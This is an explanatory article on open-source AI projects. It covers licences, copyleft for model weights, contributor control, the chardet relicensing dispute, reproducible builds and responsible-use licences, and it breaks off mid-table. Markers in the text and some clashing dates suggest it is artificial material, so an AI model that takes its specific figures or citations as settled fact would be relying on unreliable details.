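# Contributor control and corporate adoption in open-source AI projects

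## What does it mean for contributors to control an open-source AI project?

The copyright holders of open-source software let anyone run it, read its code, change it and pass it on. In open-source AI projects, volunteers, universities, non-profits and companies publish the code of AI systems, the trained models and sometimes the data behind them, and others build on this work. Some projects produce language models, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and others produce tools, including ones for testing whether a model behaves safely.

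A contributor is anyone, paid or unpaid, who gives an open-source AI project code, data, computing power, evaluation or other work. Contributors control a project when they, rather than one company, decide its direction and the terms on which others use it. Projects try to secure this control through licences, voting rules, data agreements and technical design. Each of these can discourage companies from adopting the project, and a project that companies avoid may have little effect on the AI systems most people use.

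### The parts of an AI project

Anyone with the source code of an ordinary program has nearly everything needed to continue it, but AI systems have more parts. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide them into hardware, data, source code, weights, safety systems and operational records, each of which a developer can open or close separately. As an organisation, a project also has a name and accounts.

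| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs that prepare the data, define the model, train it and run it | Volunteers, academics, company employees |
| Training data | Text, images, recordings and labels from which the model learns | People who write and post online, paid labellers, archives, data brokers |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which largely fix what it can do | Whoever ran the training |
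| Evaluation tools | Test questions, scoring programs, safety checks | Researchers, subject experts, outside testers |
| Computing power | Specialised chips and the data centres that house them | Chip and cloud companies, public supercomputing centres |
| Name and accounts | Trademark, code repository, download pages, passwords | A founder, a company or a foundation |

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* reports a consensus that the key elements are training data, code and parameters (weights and similar settings). A project can publish all three, but computing power is used up by each user, and somebody has to pay for it. Copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas the developer Christopher Moran, in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3,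 OpenAI's 2020 language model. A group with open code but no chips therefore depends on whoever lends it computing power. The lender need not be a company. In Switzerland, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

### Licences, agreements and forks

Under copyright, only the author may copy or change code by default, so code without a licence is closed even if anyone can read it. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance. *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* (Robertson, 2026) sorts these licences into two groups by what people must do when they share a changed copy.

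A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows use in closed products and requires little beyond credit. A company can improve an MIT-licensed data-loading library and sell the result without sharing the improved source code, provided it keeps the copyright notice. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to give recipients the same freedoms. The website software WordPress is under the GPL, so a firm that distributes a modified version must license it under the GPL too.

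The GPL requires source code to be shared only when someone distributes a copy of the program, so a firm can alter a GPL program, run it on its own servers for paying customers, and keep the changes to itself. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), a network copyleft licence, closes this gap. A firm that offers its modified version as an online service must also offer the source code to its users. Moran, in The Gradient, traced the AGPL to the spread of cloud software and observed that commercial machine learning mostly runs in the cloud. It is less clear how far copyleft on code applies to weights and data, since a program's licence does not automatically cover what the program produces.

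An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. Outsiders can run such a model and train it further for their own purposes, but they usually cannot retrace how the developer made it because the training code and dataset tend to stay private, as the Open Source Initiative (the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition) points out.

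A fork is a separate project that continues from a copy of another project's released work. In Robertson's example, a website plugin goes a year without updates, and a developer copies the code, repairs it and ships a new version without asking anyone.

A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract by which contributors give a project's owner rights over their work, often including the right to change its licence. Suppose a student signs a CLA and sends a bug fix to a company's GPL-licensed testing library. The company may later sell a closed version of the library that includes the fix. Without the CLA, the student would keep the copyright in the fix, and the company would have to get the student's permission to use it in a closed version or write its own. As far as Robertson could find, WordPress has no CLA. Its contributors each keep their copyright, so no single owner can make the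 code closed-source.

### What counts as open source

The Open Source Definition sets ten criteria for licences. Among other things, a licence must allow anyone to redistribute the software, must allow modified versions, and must not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The program must come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. A ban on commercial use fails the sixth criterion, which covers fields of endeavour. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that a licence may not restrict business use, and explains why: "We want commercial users to join our community, not feel excluded from it." The same criterion rules out other use restrictions, meaning licence terms that forbid stated purposes or kinds of user, such as arms makers. Copyleft licences meet the criterion because they allow use for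 any purpose and attach conditions only to sharing.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer has to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data ("data information") detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition allows copyleft terms, which require modified versions to stay under the same terms, but it contains no safety requirements.

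The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all of their training data, and this is its most disputed feature. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records, which a developer may lawfully train on but not distribute, and argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The security technologist Bruce Schneier replied in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data is the source code for a neural network, and that industry seemed to have co-opted the Initiative. The dispute matters to contributors who may one day want to leave a project and rebuild its model, because they can work from a description of a missing dataset only if they can find or buy similar data.

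Few well-known models meet even the looser standard. In a trial run of the definition, volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo (from the research institute AI2), Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, among others. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, would probably have passed under different legal terms. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the data information the definition requires. The definition may change. In November, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced the first of a series of meetings on its future.

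### The split between free software and open source

The sixth criterion's openness to business use goes back to a dispute in the late 1990s. Richard Stallman had campaigned since 1983 for free software, meaning free in the sense of liberty. He believed users have a moral right to run, study, change and share the programs they use, and he launched the GNU project and its General Public License to protect that right. In early 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, for business reasons.

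According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), a small group met in Palo Alto on 3 February to make use of the attention. They wanted a label that would separate the business case from the philosophy and politics of "free software", and chose "open source". Christine Peterson, then executive director of the Foresight Institute, had come up with the term, as she recounts in *How I coined the term 'open source'*. Later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Initiative. Its definition of open source was a light revision of guidelines Perens had drafted for Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system. In April a meeting of leading developers voted for the new label, with the stated aim of persuading companies by appealing to their self-interest.

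The free software and open source camps accepted almost the same licences, and neither wanted to bar companies. Free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, including commercial ones. The camps disagreed about what to tell companies, and about how much a company's adoption mattered if it didn't care about the principle of software freedom. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman grants that the practical pitch for open source brought in many businesses. He objects that people who came for convenience will leave as soon as a closed product is more convenient.

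Nobel and colleagues credit the term "open source" with setting off widespread adoption of projects such as Linux and Apache. That may overstate the term's effect, since Apache was already the most popular web server before anyone coined it. They are more convincing when they say that IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are now among the leading private contributors to open source, often on their own terms.

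### Access, control, adoption and influence

Open-source licences grant the right to use, copy and change what a project has released (access rights), but not the right to decide what the project does next (control rights). Robertson lists some things that no licence settles, including the project's name, accounts and votes.

A company can let everyone use a project and still decide its future alone. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but, according to Nobel and colleagues, kept significant control over the training data, safety mechanisms and deployment infrastructure. Developers outside Meta could adapt Llama 2 but had no vote on Llama 3. Today's most popular open models also come from companies that keep similar control. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In Debian,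 by contrast, the developers approve the project's policies themselves, and any company may use or sell the system without asking them.

Several parties can also share control of a project. The programming language PHP recently changed its licence after a vote of 51 to 0, with two abstentions. According to Robertson, the proposal drew its legal authority from a clause in the old licence, not from the vote. That clause let a body called the PHP Group change the terms without contributors' approval. Robertson adds that the proposal recognised one company, Perforce Software, as the only party able to change the licence of PHP's core engine, so on that reading even a unanimous vote needed Perforce's cooperation.

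Access rights let unhappy contributors leave and fork the project. The prospect of a fork restrains an owner, though less in AI than elsewhere, because people who leave can take the code and the weights but not the computing power, the accounts or the name. If the owner never described the training data, they may also be unable to train a successor. A trademark can make even ordinary code harder to fork. Stallman cites the compiler for the Rust programming language, whose trademark conditions, as he reads them, forbid anyone to distribute a modified version without first removing every use of the mark. Some projects give the name and other assets to a neutral non-profit foundation so that no single company holds them.

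Adoption also differs from influence. Adoption means that others use a project's code, models, data or methods, and corporate adoption means that companies do. Influence is any effect a project has on what others build or do, whether or not they use its work. For example, an AI company might run a public safety test on every model it makes, publish the scores and change nothing in response. The test would be used heavily but have very little influence on safety.

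A project can also influence organizations that don't adopt it, and that influence is not always welcome. Nobel and colleagues recount that Apple helped develop LLVM, a permissively licensed set of tools for building compilers, to avoid the GPL terms of the GNU project's own compiler. A project's ideas spread more easily than its software. The Open Source Initiative notes that the four freedoms in the Open Source AI Definition come from the Free Software Definition, and they apply to developers who may never have used a GNU program.

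### One testing tool under three licences

Imagine a tool called Plumbline. A dozen researchers and volunteers write it, own the name and the repository together, and settle disputes by vote. They don't use a contributor licence agreement (CLA). Plumbline runs a language model through several thousand test conversations and scores how often the model deceives its user or helps with a dangerous request. The group releases version 1 under the MIT licence, version 2 under the AGPL and version 3 under a licence that forbids commercial use.

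| Version | Who may use it | Who may close their changes | Who decides Plumbline's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MIT | Anyone, including AI companies | Anyone who keeps the copyright notice | The group, by vote |
| 2, AGPL | Anyone, including AI companies | Only those who neither distribute their version nor offer it to outsiders online | The group, by vote |
| 3, non-commercial | Universities, hobbyists and other non-commercial users; companies need separate permission | Non-commercial users, unless the licence also has a share-alike term | The group, by vote |

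The last column is the same for all three licences. If a company owned the name and the repository, every row would read "the company". The licence does change how easily others can get round the group's decisions. Under MIT, an AI company that dislikes a vote can fork Plumbline, put twenty engineers on the copy and keep the results secret. Under the AGPL, it can still fork, but anyone who receives its version, or uses it as an online service, can get the source and carry the improvements back. Under the non-commercial licence, it cannot build on the new version without permission.

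Plumbline would get back less modified code under the AGPL than the group might hope. A firm that sells model testing through a website would have to offer its customers the code of its modified version. But an AI company that adds better tests and runs them in-house on its own unreleased models would not have to share them with outsiders, and in-house testing is the most likely use of such a tool. The company's lawyers may still reject the AGPL version out of caution.

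Changing licences has limits. Everyone who holds a copy of version 1 keeps the MIT terms for that copy, so a company can keep developing it and ignore the later versions. Because the group has no CLA, it cannot move to version 3 until everyone who added code under the AGPL agrees or someone rewrites the code of those who refuse.

Version 3 also puts Plumbline outside the Open Source Definition. The group's vote now has more power than ever because no company can lawfully bypass it, but the companies training the most capable models may not run the tool. Under version 1, those companies could start testing immediately, but the group would have no right to learn the results.

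## How do copyleft licences stop companies from closing shared AI work?

The GPL and the AGPL require companies to share source code when they give someone a copy of the software. The AGPL also requires this when they offer a modified version online. Both rules work well enough for code, within limits that companies can exploit. Whether they work for trained weights depends on legal questions that courts have not answered, and AI tools that rewrite code have begun to weaken them even for ordinary software.

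### What triggers the duty to share

Version 3 of the GPL defines "conveying" a program as any transfer that enables another party to make or receive a copy. A company that conveys a changed program must state that it changed it, keep the existing notices and license the whole work under the GPL. It must also provide the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, along with the scripts that build and install the program. The company may not add its own restrictions, such as a ban on use by competitors.

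Suppose a firm modifies the AGPL version of Plumbline, an imaginary tool for testing language models, and sells it to three banks with the source included. The AGPL does not require the firm to release the code to the public, but any of the banks may publish it, and the firm cannot forbid them.

A company that runs a modified GPL program on its own or rented servers is not conveying it, even if customers use it through a website. The company can also send the code to a contractor who works on it exclusively for them.

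Section 13 of the AGPL extends copyleft to online services by requiring a company that modifies a program and runs it as a service to offer users the source. A company that hosts an unmodified copy does not have this duty.

A company can also build around the copyleft program without changing it. It might run Plumbline as a separate process, feed it transcripts and read back the scores, while keeping its own dashboard and test data closed. Copyleft covers only works based on the licensed program. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that nobody ever cleanly settled where such a work ends and a mere collection of programs begins. Some companies avoid the question by banning AGPL code.

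### Do the triggers work on model weights?

Suppose the Plumbline group trains a small grading model to flag deceptive answers in test conversations, and publishes the weights under the AGPL. A company downloads them, trains them further on its own data and sells access to the result through an interface. Whether the company has to share its version depends first on whether anyone owns copyright in the weights.

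If copyright does not cover a model's weights, a company needs no permission to use them and can ignore the licence's conditions. Most countries protect only works with a human author, and nobody chooses the individual weights during training. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the Free Software Foundation Europe, treats the UK and Ireland as exceptions to the human-author requirement. The article is about code written by language models, but weights raise the same problem.

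On the other side, people do choose the architecture, the data and the training settings. inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses* likens weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which copyright does protect. The comparison accurately describes how weights function, but it is weaker as a claim about authorship. A compiler translates what a programmer wrote, whereas training turns other people's text or images into numbers that no programmer wrote in any form.

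A publisher can also ask downloaders to accept a contract, which can be binding even without copyright. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that gets the weights from a third party may not have done so.

If weights do carry copyright, whether the company's fine-tuned model is a derivative work probably depends on how the company made it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, make one model from another. The last column of the table applies ordinary copyright reasoning to five of these methods, but courts have not yet tested its conclusions.

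| Method | What the new model takes from the old one | Likely strength of a copyleft claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The old weights, adjusted by further training | Strong |
| Quantisation | The old weights, stored at lower precision | Strong, since the result is close to a plain copy |
| Merging | The old weights, blended with those of other models | Fairly strong, though the old model's share may be hard to identify |
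| Adapter | Nothing in the adapter file itself, which works only on top of the old weights | Weak for the file alone, strong if someone ships both together |
| Distillation | Behaviour only, because a new model learns to imitate the old one | Weak |

A company that sells access to a model through an interface is not conveying it in the GPL's sense, so the GPL would not require the company to share its version, however strong the licence's duty to share copies. The AGPL would require this if the company had modified the model. But the AGPL defines modifying as copying or adapting a work in a way that requires copyright permission. If the weights carry no copyright, a company can retrain them without modifying them in the AGPL's sense.

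A company that accepts its duty to share can still dispute what it must share. Developers usually adapt a model by training the released weights further, so the company can offer its new weights and argue that these are the preferred form for making changes. According to inno3, the Free Software Foundation holds that the training code and data must also be free. If the company's interpretation prevails, the Plumbline group gets back a better grading model but cannot see which conversations improved it.

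The group may also never learn that the company used its model. *For Approval* (Maffulli, 2026) quotes an August 2026 email from the licensing researcher Moming Duan on why such disputes differ from software disputes. A software copyright holder can read the suspect source code and point to the copied lines, but weights are tables of numbers that can't be read that way.

### Where the GPL failed in a systematic test

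Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already tested the licences more systematically in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, which they presented at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026. They turned the terms of several dozen licences into machine-readable rules and wrote a program that works out which duties each step of an AI project triggers. To catch as many duties as possible, they had the program count weights and datasets as "source code" under the GPL.

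In Duan and colleagues' main example, a seller combines two published language models, one under the AGPL and one under the GPL, and sells access to the combined model as an online service. The program warned that the seller had to disclose source. The warning disappeared when the seller offered text generated by the combined model instead of access to it. It also disappeared when the seller hosted the AGPL model alone and unchanged, since the AGPL's network clause applies only to modified programs. Duan and colleagues conclude that a company can close a GPL-licensed model without violating any term. In *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, Yuskeselieva more cautiously describes this finding as the result of one plausible reading of the licence.

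Hosting an unchanged model is the less serious of these loopholes, because everyone else can still download the original. Contributors miss out only on what the company built around it, such as prompts and filters. Selling generated text matters more, because a company can train a new model on that text and so copy the old model's behaviour without using its weights.

The results depend on how the researchers interpreted the licences, and they caution that the program does not give legal advice. They are also promoting their own remedy, a family of model licences they drafted with a law firm. However, the GPL's gap for online services is clear from a plain reading of the licence.

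### Three attempts to close the gaps

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* applies the idea behind the AGPL to AI models. It defines a "derived model" as any model based on the licensed one, and modifying includes training a model or combining it with another. A company that fine-tunes a licensed model and lets users interact with it over a network must give them a way to obtain the fine-tuned model. If users interact only with the derived model, the company may offer just that model and keep the rest of its service closed. The licence is also worded as an agreement, so a publisher might be able to sue for breach of contract if a copyright claim failed.

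The makers of several anime-style image models, including Animagine XL 3.0 and the first release of Illustrious XL, have adopted this approach. They use a variant of the licence called 1.0-SD, written to fit the terms of Stable Diffusion, the image model both are built on.

The Fair AI Public License has three gaps that a company could use to keep AI work closed. It excludes training datasets from the source code that a company must share. It does not cover a model's output, so a company that trains a new model on generated images could argue that it has no obligations under the licence. It also lets anyone choose the ordinary AGPL instead, so a company could take that option and argue that training does not count as modification.

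inno3, a French consultancy, leaves existing licences untouched. Its note, still a draft in version 1.1 of June 2026, is a statement that copyright holders attach to a copyleft program to explain how they read the licence when the program contains a model. Under the note, a trained model that determines how part of the program behaves is part of the program. Whoever distributes the program must supply the following for that model:

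- its architecture and weights
- the code and settings used to train and test it
- a description of the training data good enough to assemble an equivalent set, the data itself where the law allows its release, or a list of where to get it
- instructions for retraining the model and putting it back into the program

Such a note has worked for Linux. Since the early 1990s, the kernel's copyright holders have stated that ordinary programs running on Linux are not derivative works, and industry has relied on that statement though no court has ruled on it. inno3 concedes that a judge could disagree with its note, but argues that a company would find it hard to claim it had understood the licence in a way the owners had expressly ruled out.

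However, the Linux note reassured companies, while the new note places more demands on them and gives them less reason to accept it. The new note also does not cover a model that the program calls through a public interface, and for models trained by someone else it calls mainly for documentation. In a project like Plumbline, where each contributor keeps copyright, many people would have to endorse the note before it could cover the whole program. inno3 plans to try it first on Hermine, a licence-compliance tool that it helps maintain and that does not yet contain a model.

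Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) make the most far-reaching proposal in *The case for contextual copyleft*. Their Contextual Copyleft AI licence would extend the duty to share from code to any generative model trained on it. Suppose the Plumbline group put its code under this licence and an AI company included it in a coding assistant's training data. The assistant would count as a derivative work, and the company would have to make the assistant's architecture and training data freely available.

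Shanklin and colleagues ask whether current copyright law allows the proposed licence, whether the reasons for copyleft in software carry over to AI, and how the benefits compare with the risks in both settings. They expect the licence to give developers more control, encourage open-source AI and discourage companies from calling closed models open. They also accept that open models are easier to misuse, and recommend the licence only alongside regulation of how people use AI.

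The legal part is the hardest. The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that the licence would work only if training on protected code is not fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), discussing the Creative Commons licences that many authors and publishers use for text and images, explains that a licence can add to the permissions copyright law already gives but cannot take any away. If training is fair use, an AI company doesn't need the licence and so isn't bound by its conditions.

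*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists one US ruling that training AI on copyrighted work was fair use, in Bartz v. Anthropic, and one that it was not, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Neither case concerned copyleft code. In the European Union, according to Hollich, the ruling in Like Company v. Google allowed training under the exception for text and data mining. But EU law lets copyright owners opt out of that exception for commercial uses. If they do, a company would need permission, which a copyleft author could grant on conditions.

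Courts also disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training material, which affects whether it can be a derivative work. According to Hollich, a UK court found that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of the works it was trained on, while a German court found that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics. In Germany, a coding model that can reproduce long passages of a copyleft program would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that cannot.

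Supporters can fairly argue that without such a rule, training removes the licence terms from copyleft code on a large scale. A study by Katzy and colleagues, cited by inno3, found about 16 million strong copyleft notices among 171 million comments at the start of files in training datasets. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant objected that nobody would accept a software standard that ignored the licences of a program's components.

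inno3 thinks the contextual licence may reach too far, however, because a duty to release everything else in a training set could conflict with the Open Source Definition's protection for other, independent software. The likeliest practical result is also a disappointing one for contributors. A company that cannot lawfully publish the rest of its training data would filter out the licensed code, and the contextual licence would work as an opt-out from training without opening any models.

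Big industry bodies have moved towards permissive licences instead. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence written for models, in May 2026. Hatta notes that OpenMDW is permissive, so it solves the poor fit between software licences and models but doesn't require anyone to share improvements.

### How often licence terms disappear

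A duty to share can protect models built from the original only if each developer in the chain passes it on. On Hugging Face, developers often fail to do so. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the licence fields were empty. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, then compared the licences of parent and child models. Incompatible terms appeared in 34.8% of licence patterns before they filled the gaps and 36.8% afterwards.

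| Type of conflict | Share of conflicts before filling gaps | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial parent, commercial child | 44.7% | 40.4% |
| Share-alike parent, child under a different licence | 14.0% | 18.7% |

Another 19.3% of conflicts involved models whose developers had dropped restrictions written specifically for AI. The figures calculated after filling in missing labels depend on predictions, which may be wrong for individual models. But the rate of conflict barely changed when the number of visible chains more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356, so missing labels alone do not explain the conflicts.

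Duan and colleagues give an example of how licence terms get lost. The developers of MixLoRA published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but they had built it on Llama 2, which comes with Meta's conditions, and trained it on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. A company that read only MixLoRA's licence would not know about these other terms.

Some developers cannot choose copyleft. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the GPL's ban on extra restrictions as a particular difficulty for models. A group that fine-tunes a Llama model cannot put the result under the GPL, because Meta's licence restricts how people may use it and the GPL forbids passing on such restrictions.

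### AI rewriting and the chardet dispute

Copyright protects the way a programmer writes something, but not what the program does, so a company has always been free to write its own version of a copyleft program from scratch. The traditional method is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and describes its functions, and another team that has never seen the code writes a replacement. This was slow and usually cost more than complying with the licence, but AI coding tools have made rewriting faster and cheaper.

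The best-known case so far concerns chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library but keeps changes to the library under the same terms. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012, according to the developer Simon Willison. Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, which could not accept LGPL code, but in 2021 he wrote that there was no way to change the licence.

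On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. According to Hatta, Blanchard used an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude, to rewrite the library in about five working days, and cited a 48-fold gain in speed. Two days after the release, Pilgrim opened a public complaint titled "No right to relicense this project".

*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had modified LGPL code and so had to keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim also argued that they knew the old code too well to claim a clean-room rewrite, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to ensure new code is independent, and described starting from an empty repository, telling Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewing every part of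 the result. *The Chardet Controversy* (Meeker) reports that a plagiarism detector found less than 1.3% structural similarity between the new code and any earlier release.

Blanchard's evidence has weaknesses. Corbet credits Willison with noticing that Claude read the old source at one point, and adds that its training data surely included earlier versions of chardet. Low similarity also does not prove independence. Corbet observes that if someone translated chardet into another programming language, a comparison tool would find little similarity, yet most people would still call the result a derivative.

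Even so, Blanchard seems to have the better legal case. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis for concluding that the new version had to be under the LGPL. Nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. No court had considered the matter when Hatta wrote, and a lawsuit would cost Pilgrim a great deal and he might not win.

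Control of the chardet name mattered as much as the rewrite. Corbet thinks a new library with the same functions and a different name would have caused much less of a stir. Blanchard controlled chardet's releases, so he could replace the original with the rewrite, and Pilgrim's copyright in the old code gave him no say over later releases under that name.

AI-written code is also a problem for copyleft projects, because a program with no human author in the legal sense may be in the public domain, where anyone can use it without conditions. This matters little for an MIT project, but if a GPL project accepts large amounts of AI-written code, its licence could cover only the parts people wrote. Hollich notes, however, that the US Copyright Office decides such questions case by case.

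Hatta argues that copyleft always relied on rewriting code being more expensive than complying with the licence. Rewriting is already cheaper for small libraries, and Hatta thinks only the largest and most complex systems will stay protected. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, is less alarmed, and points out in *Malus* that people have long predicted the end of copyleft.

A company that rewrites a library also has to maintain it, and no longer gets the original project's fixes. That may be a good reason to comply with the licence if the library changes every week, but it hardly deters a company from rewriting a stable one like chardet, and the same AI tools make maintenance cheaper too. A company that wanted Plumbline's tests without the AGPL could have an agent build a similar tool from the group's published description of its methods. It could also imitate the group's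 grading model by training a new model on its verdicts. Neither approach would require copying anything that copyright clearly protects.

### Could reproducible builds replace copyleft?

Hatta argues that copyleft worked because anyone with a program's source code could rebuild the program, check it and change it. A language model has no such source. Its behaviour depends on the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software versions and hardware, and somebody who has only some of these cannot reconstruct the model or confirm how the developer made it.

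Hatta therefore proposes that reproducible builds take over copyleft's role. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets the same output, bit for bit. Debian and other software projects already use the method to detect tampering. If an AI company published a model with a complete list of inputs, an outside laboratory could repeat all or part of the training and confirm that the company had described the model honestly.

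The proposal has seven requirements. A developer would have to list every input, including the exact training data, make training repeatable, and specify the software and hardware. Independent bodies would check the results. Systems that improve themselves would have to keep a signed log of every change and remain reproducible after each one. Finally, the whole arrangement would have to be affordable.

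Some of the technical evidence is encouraging. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from an 8-billion-parameter language model in 1,000 repeated runs, though its system handled about 61.5% less work in the same time. Another team later cut that loss to about 34%. But these last two results mostly concern running a finished model. Repeating the training of a very large model is much harder, and Hatta accepts that requiring it for trillion-parameter models is unrealistic at 2026 prices. Hatta suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders check samples of the training process for larger ones. Hatta describes the requirement that self-improving systems stay reproducible as an open research problem.

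Exact reproduction also needs the exact data, so Hatta's scheme faces the legal obstacle that the Open Source Initiative avoided by accepting a description of the data. The scheme could also favour large companies, since they can best afford the extra computing and paperwork. In response, Hatta proposes scaling the demands to the size of the model and having neutral bodies do the checking.

A company can make its training perfectly repeatable and still keep every input secret, because a reproducible build does not oblige it to publish anything. Copyleft had legal force because a company that distributed the program without sharing its source infringed copyright. Hatta proposes using public purchasing instead, with governments requiring the first four conditions for AI used in defence, safety-critical medicine and other areas of public interest. That could give the public a way to check how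 a company built a model, but it would not give the Plumbline group a right to use the company's improvements, which is what the group wanted from the AGPL.

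## Can a licence govern how a model is used, or require safety work?

A company that complies with the GPL may use the software for anything, including mass surveillance. Some AI developers worry more about such uses than about sharing. They let companies keep improvements secret but try to rule out harmful uses through Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which researchers first proposed in 2018. Other proposals would let contributors tighten or withdraw a licence after release, or would oblige users to do safety work. Such terms are fairly easy to write, but enforcing them requires somebody to notice a violation and have both the right and the money to act on it.

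### What BLOOM's licence forbids

Several later licences, including Stable Diffusion's, adapt the licence that BigScience (2022) wrote for its language model BLOOM. It forbids thirteen uses:

- harming people, by exploiting minors, harassing or defaming others, spreading personal information that could hurt them, or manipulating vulnerable groups
- deceiving people, through impersonation, false information meant to harm, or machine-generated text without a label
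- discriminating by protected characteristics, or by social behaviour or personality
- making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations, and any use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results
- breaking any law

These bans cover the model but not the accompanying code. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BigScience chose to ban uses for which the model was technically unsuited or that raised ethical and legal concerns. It drew on its own ethical charter and the EU's planned AI Act.

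Some of the bans depend on intent, such as the one on false information, while others prohibit uses across a whole field. A clinic may not use BLOOM to explain blood-test results, however carefully it does so. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a version of the licence for any AI model, advises people in this position to ask the licensor for an exception. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf, one commenter raised "a serious concern" about the rule on labelling machine-generated text.

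### How the bans pass to later models

BLOOM's licence bans certain uses of the model. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM and sells access to the result must include those bans as an enforceable term in its customer contract, tell customers about them and give customers a copy of the licence.

The duty to pass on the bans reaches further than the GPL. BigScience counts offering the model as an online service as distribution, so the duty applies even if a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Derivatives include distilled models, meaning those trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to the licence for the project's code-writing models, gives the example of a company that turns one of these models into a coding assistant. The company may sell the assistant on its own commercial terms, but those terms must include the bans.

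Otherwise the company can do much as it likes, including charging for the model and keeping its weights, data and code secret. A RAIL licence gives contributors a say in what their work is used for, but does not stop a company from closing that work. BigCode acknowledges that the bans mean its licence does not meet the Open Source Definition.

BLOOM's licence, like the Fair AI Public License, is worded as an agreement. In the next version of its licence, BigCode made compliance with the bans a condition of permission to use the model. A user who breaks that condition loses permission, so the licensor could sue for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract, provided the model is protected by copyright.

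### How common are use restrictions?

These licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 209 RAIL repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then, RAIL licences covered 24.0% of all model repositories with a licence, second only to Apache 2.0, though they ranked fourth by downloads. Image generators made up the largest group, mainly because of Stable Diffusion.

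McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four researchers who had released well-known projects under such licences, and who said they wanted to publish their work but worried about how others would use it. One said that writing a licence "would have required resources that we didn't have", which helps explain why so many developers reuse BigScience's text.

A follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It put RAIL licences at 12.1% and open-source licences at 61.5%, and described adoption as increasing. The number of restricted models probably did rise, but their share seems to have halved. Part of the drop may come from differences in how researchers sort licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed 19.0% of licensed models in its category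 for machine-learning licences in April 2025.

The most recent figures, from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, cover only the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| Terms | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
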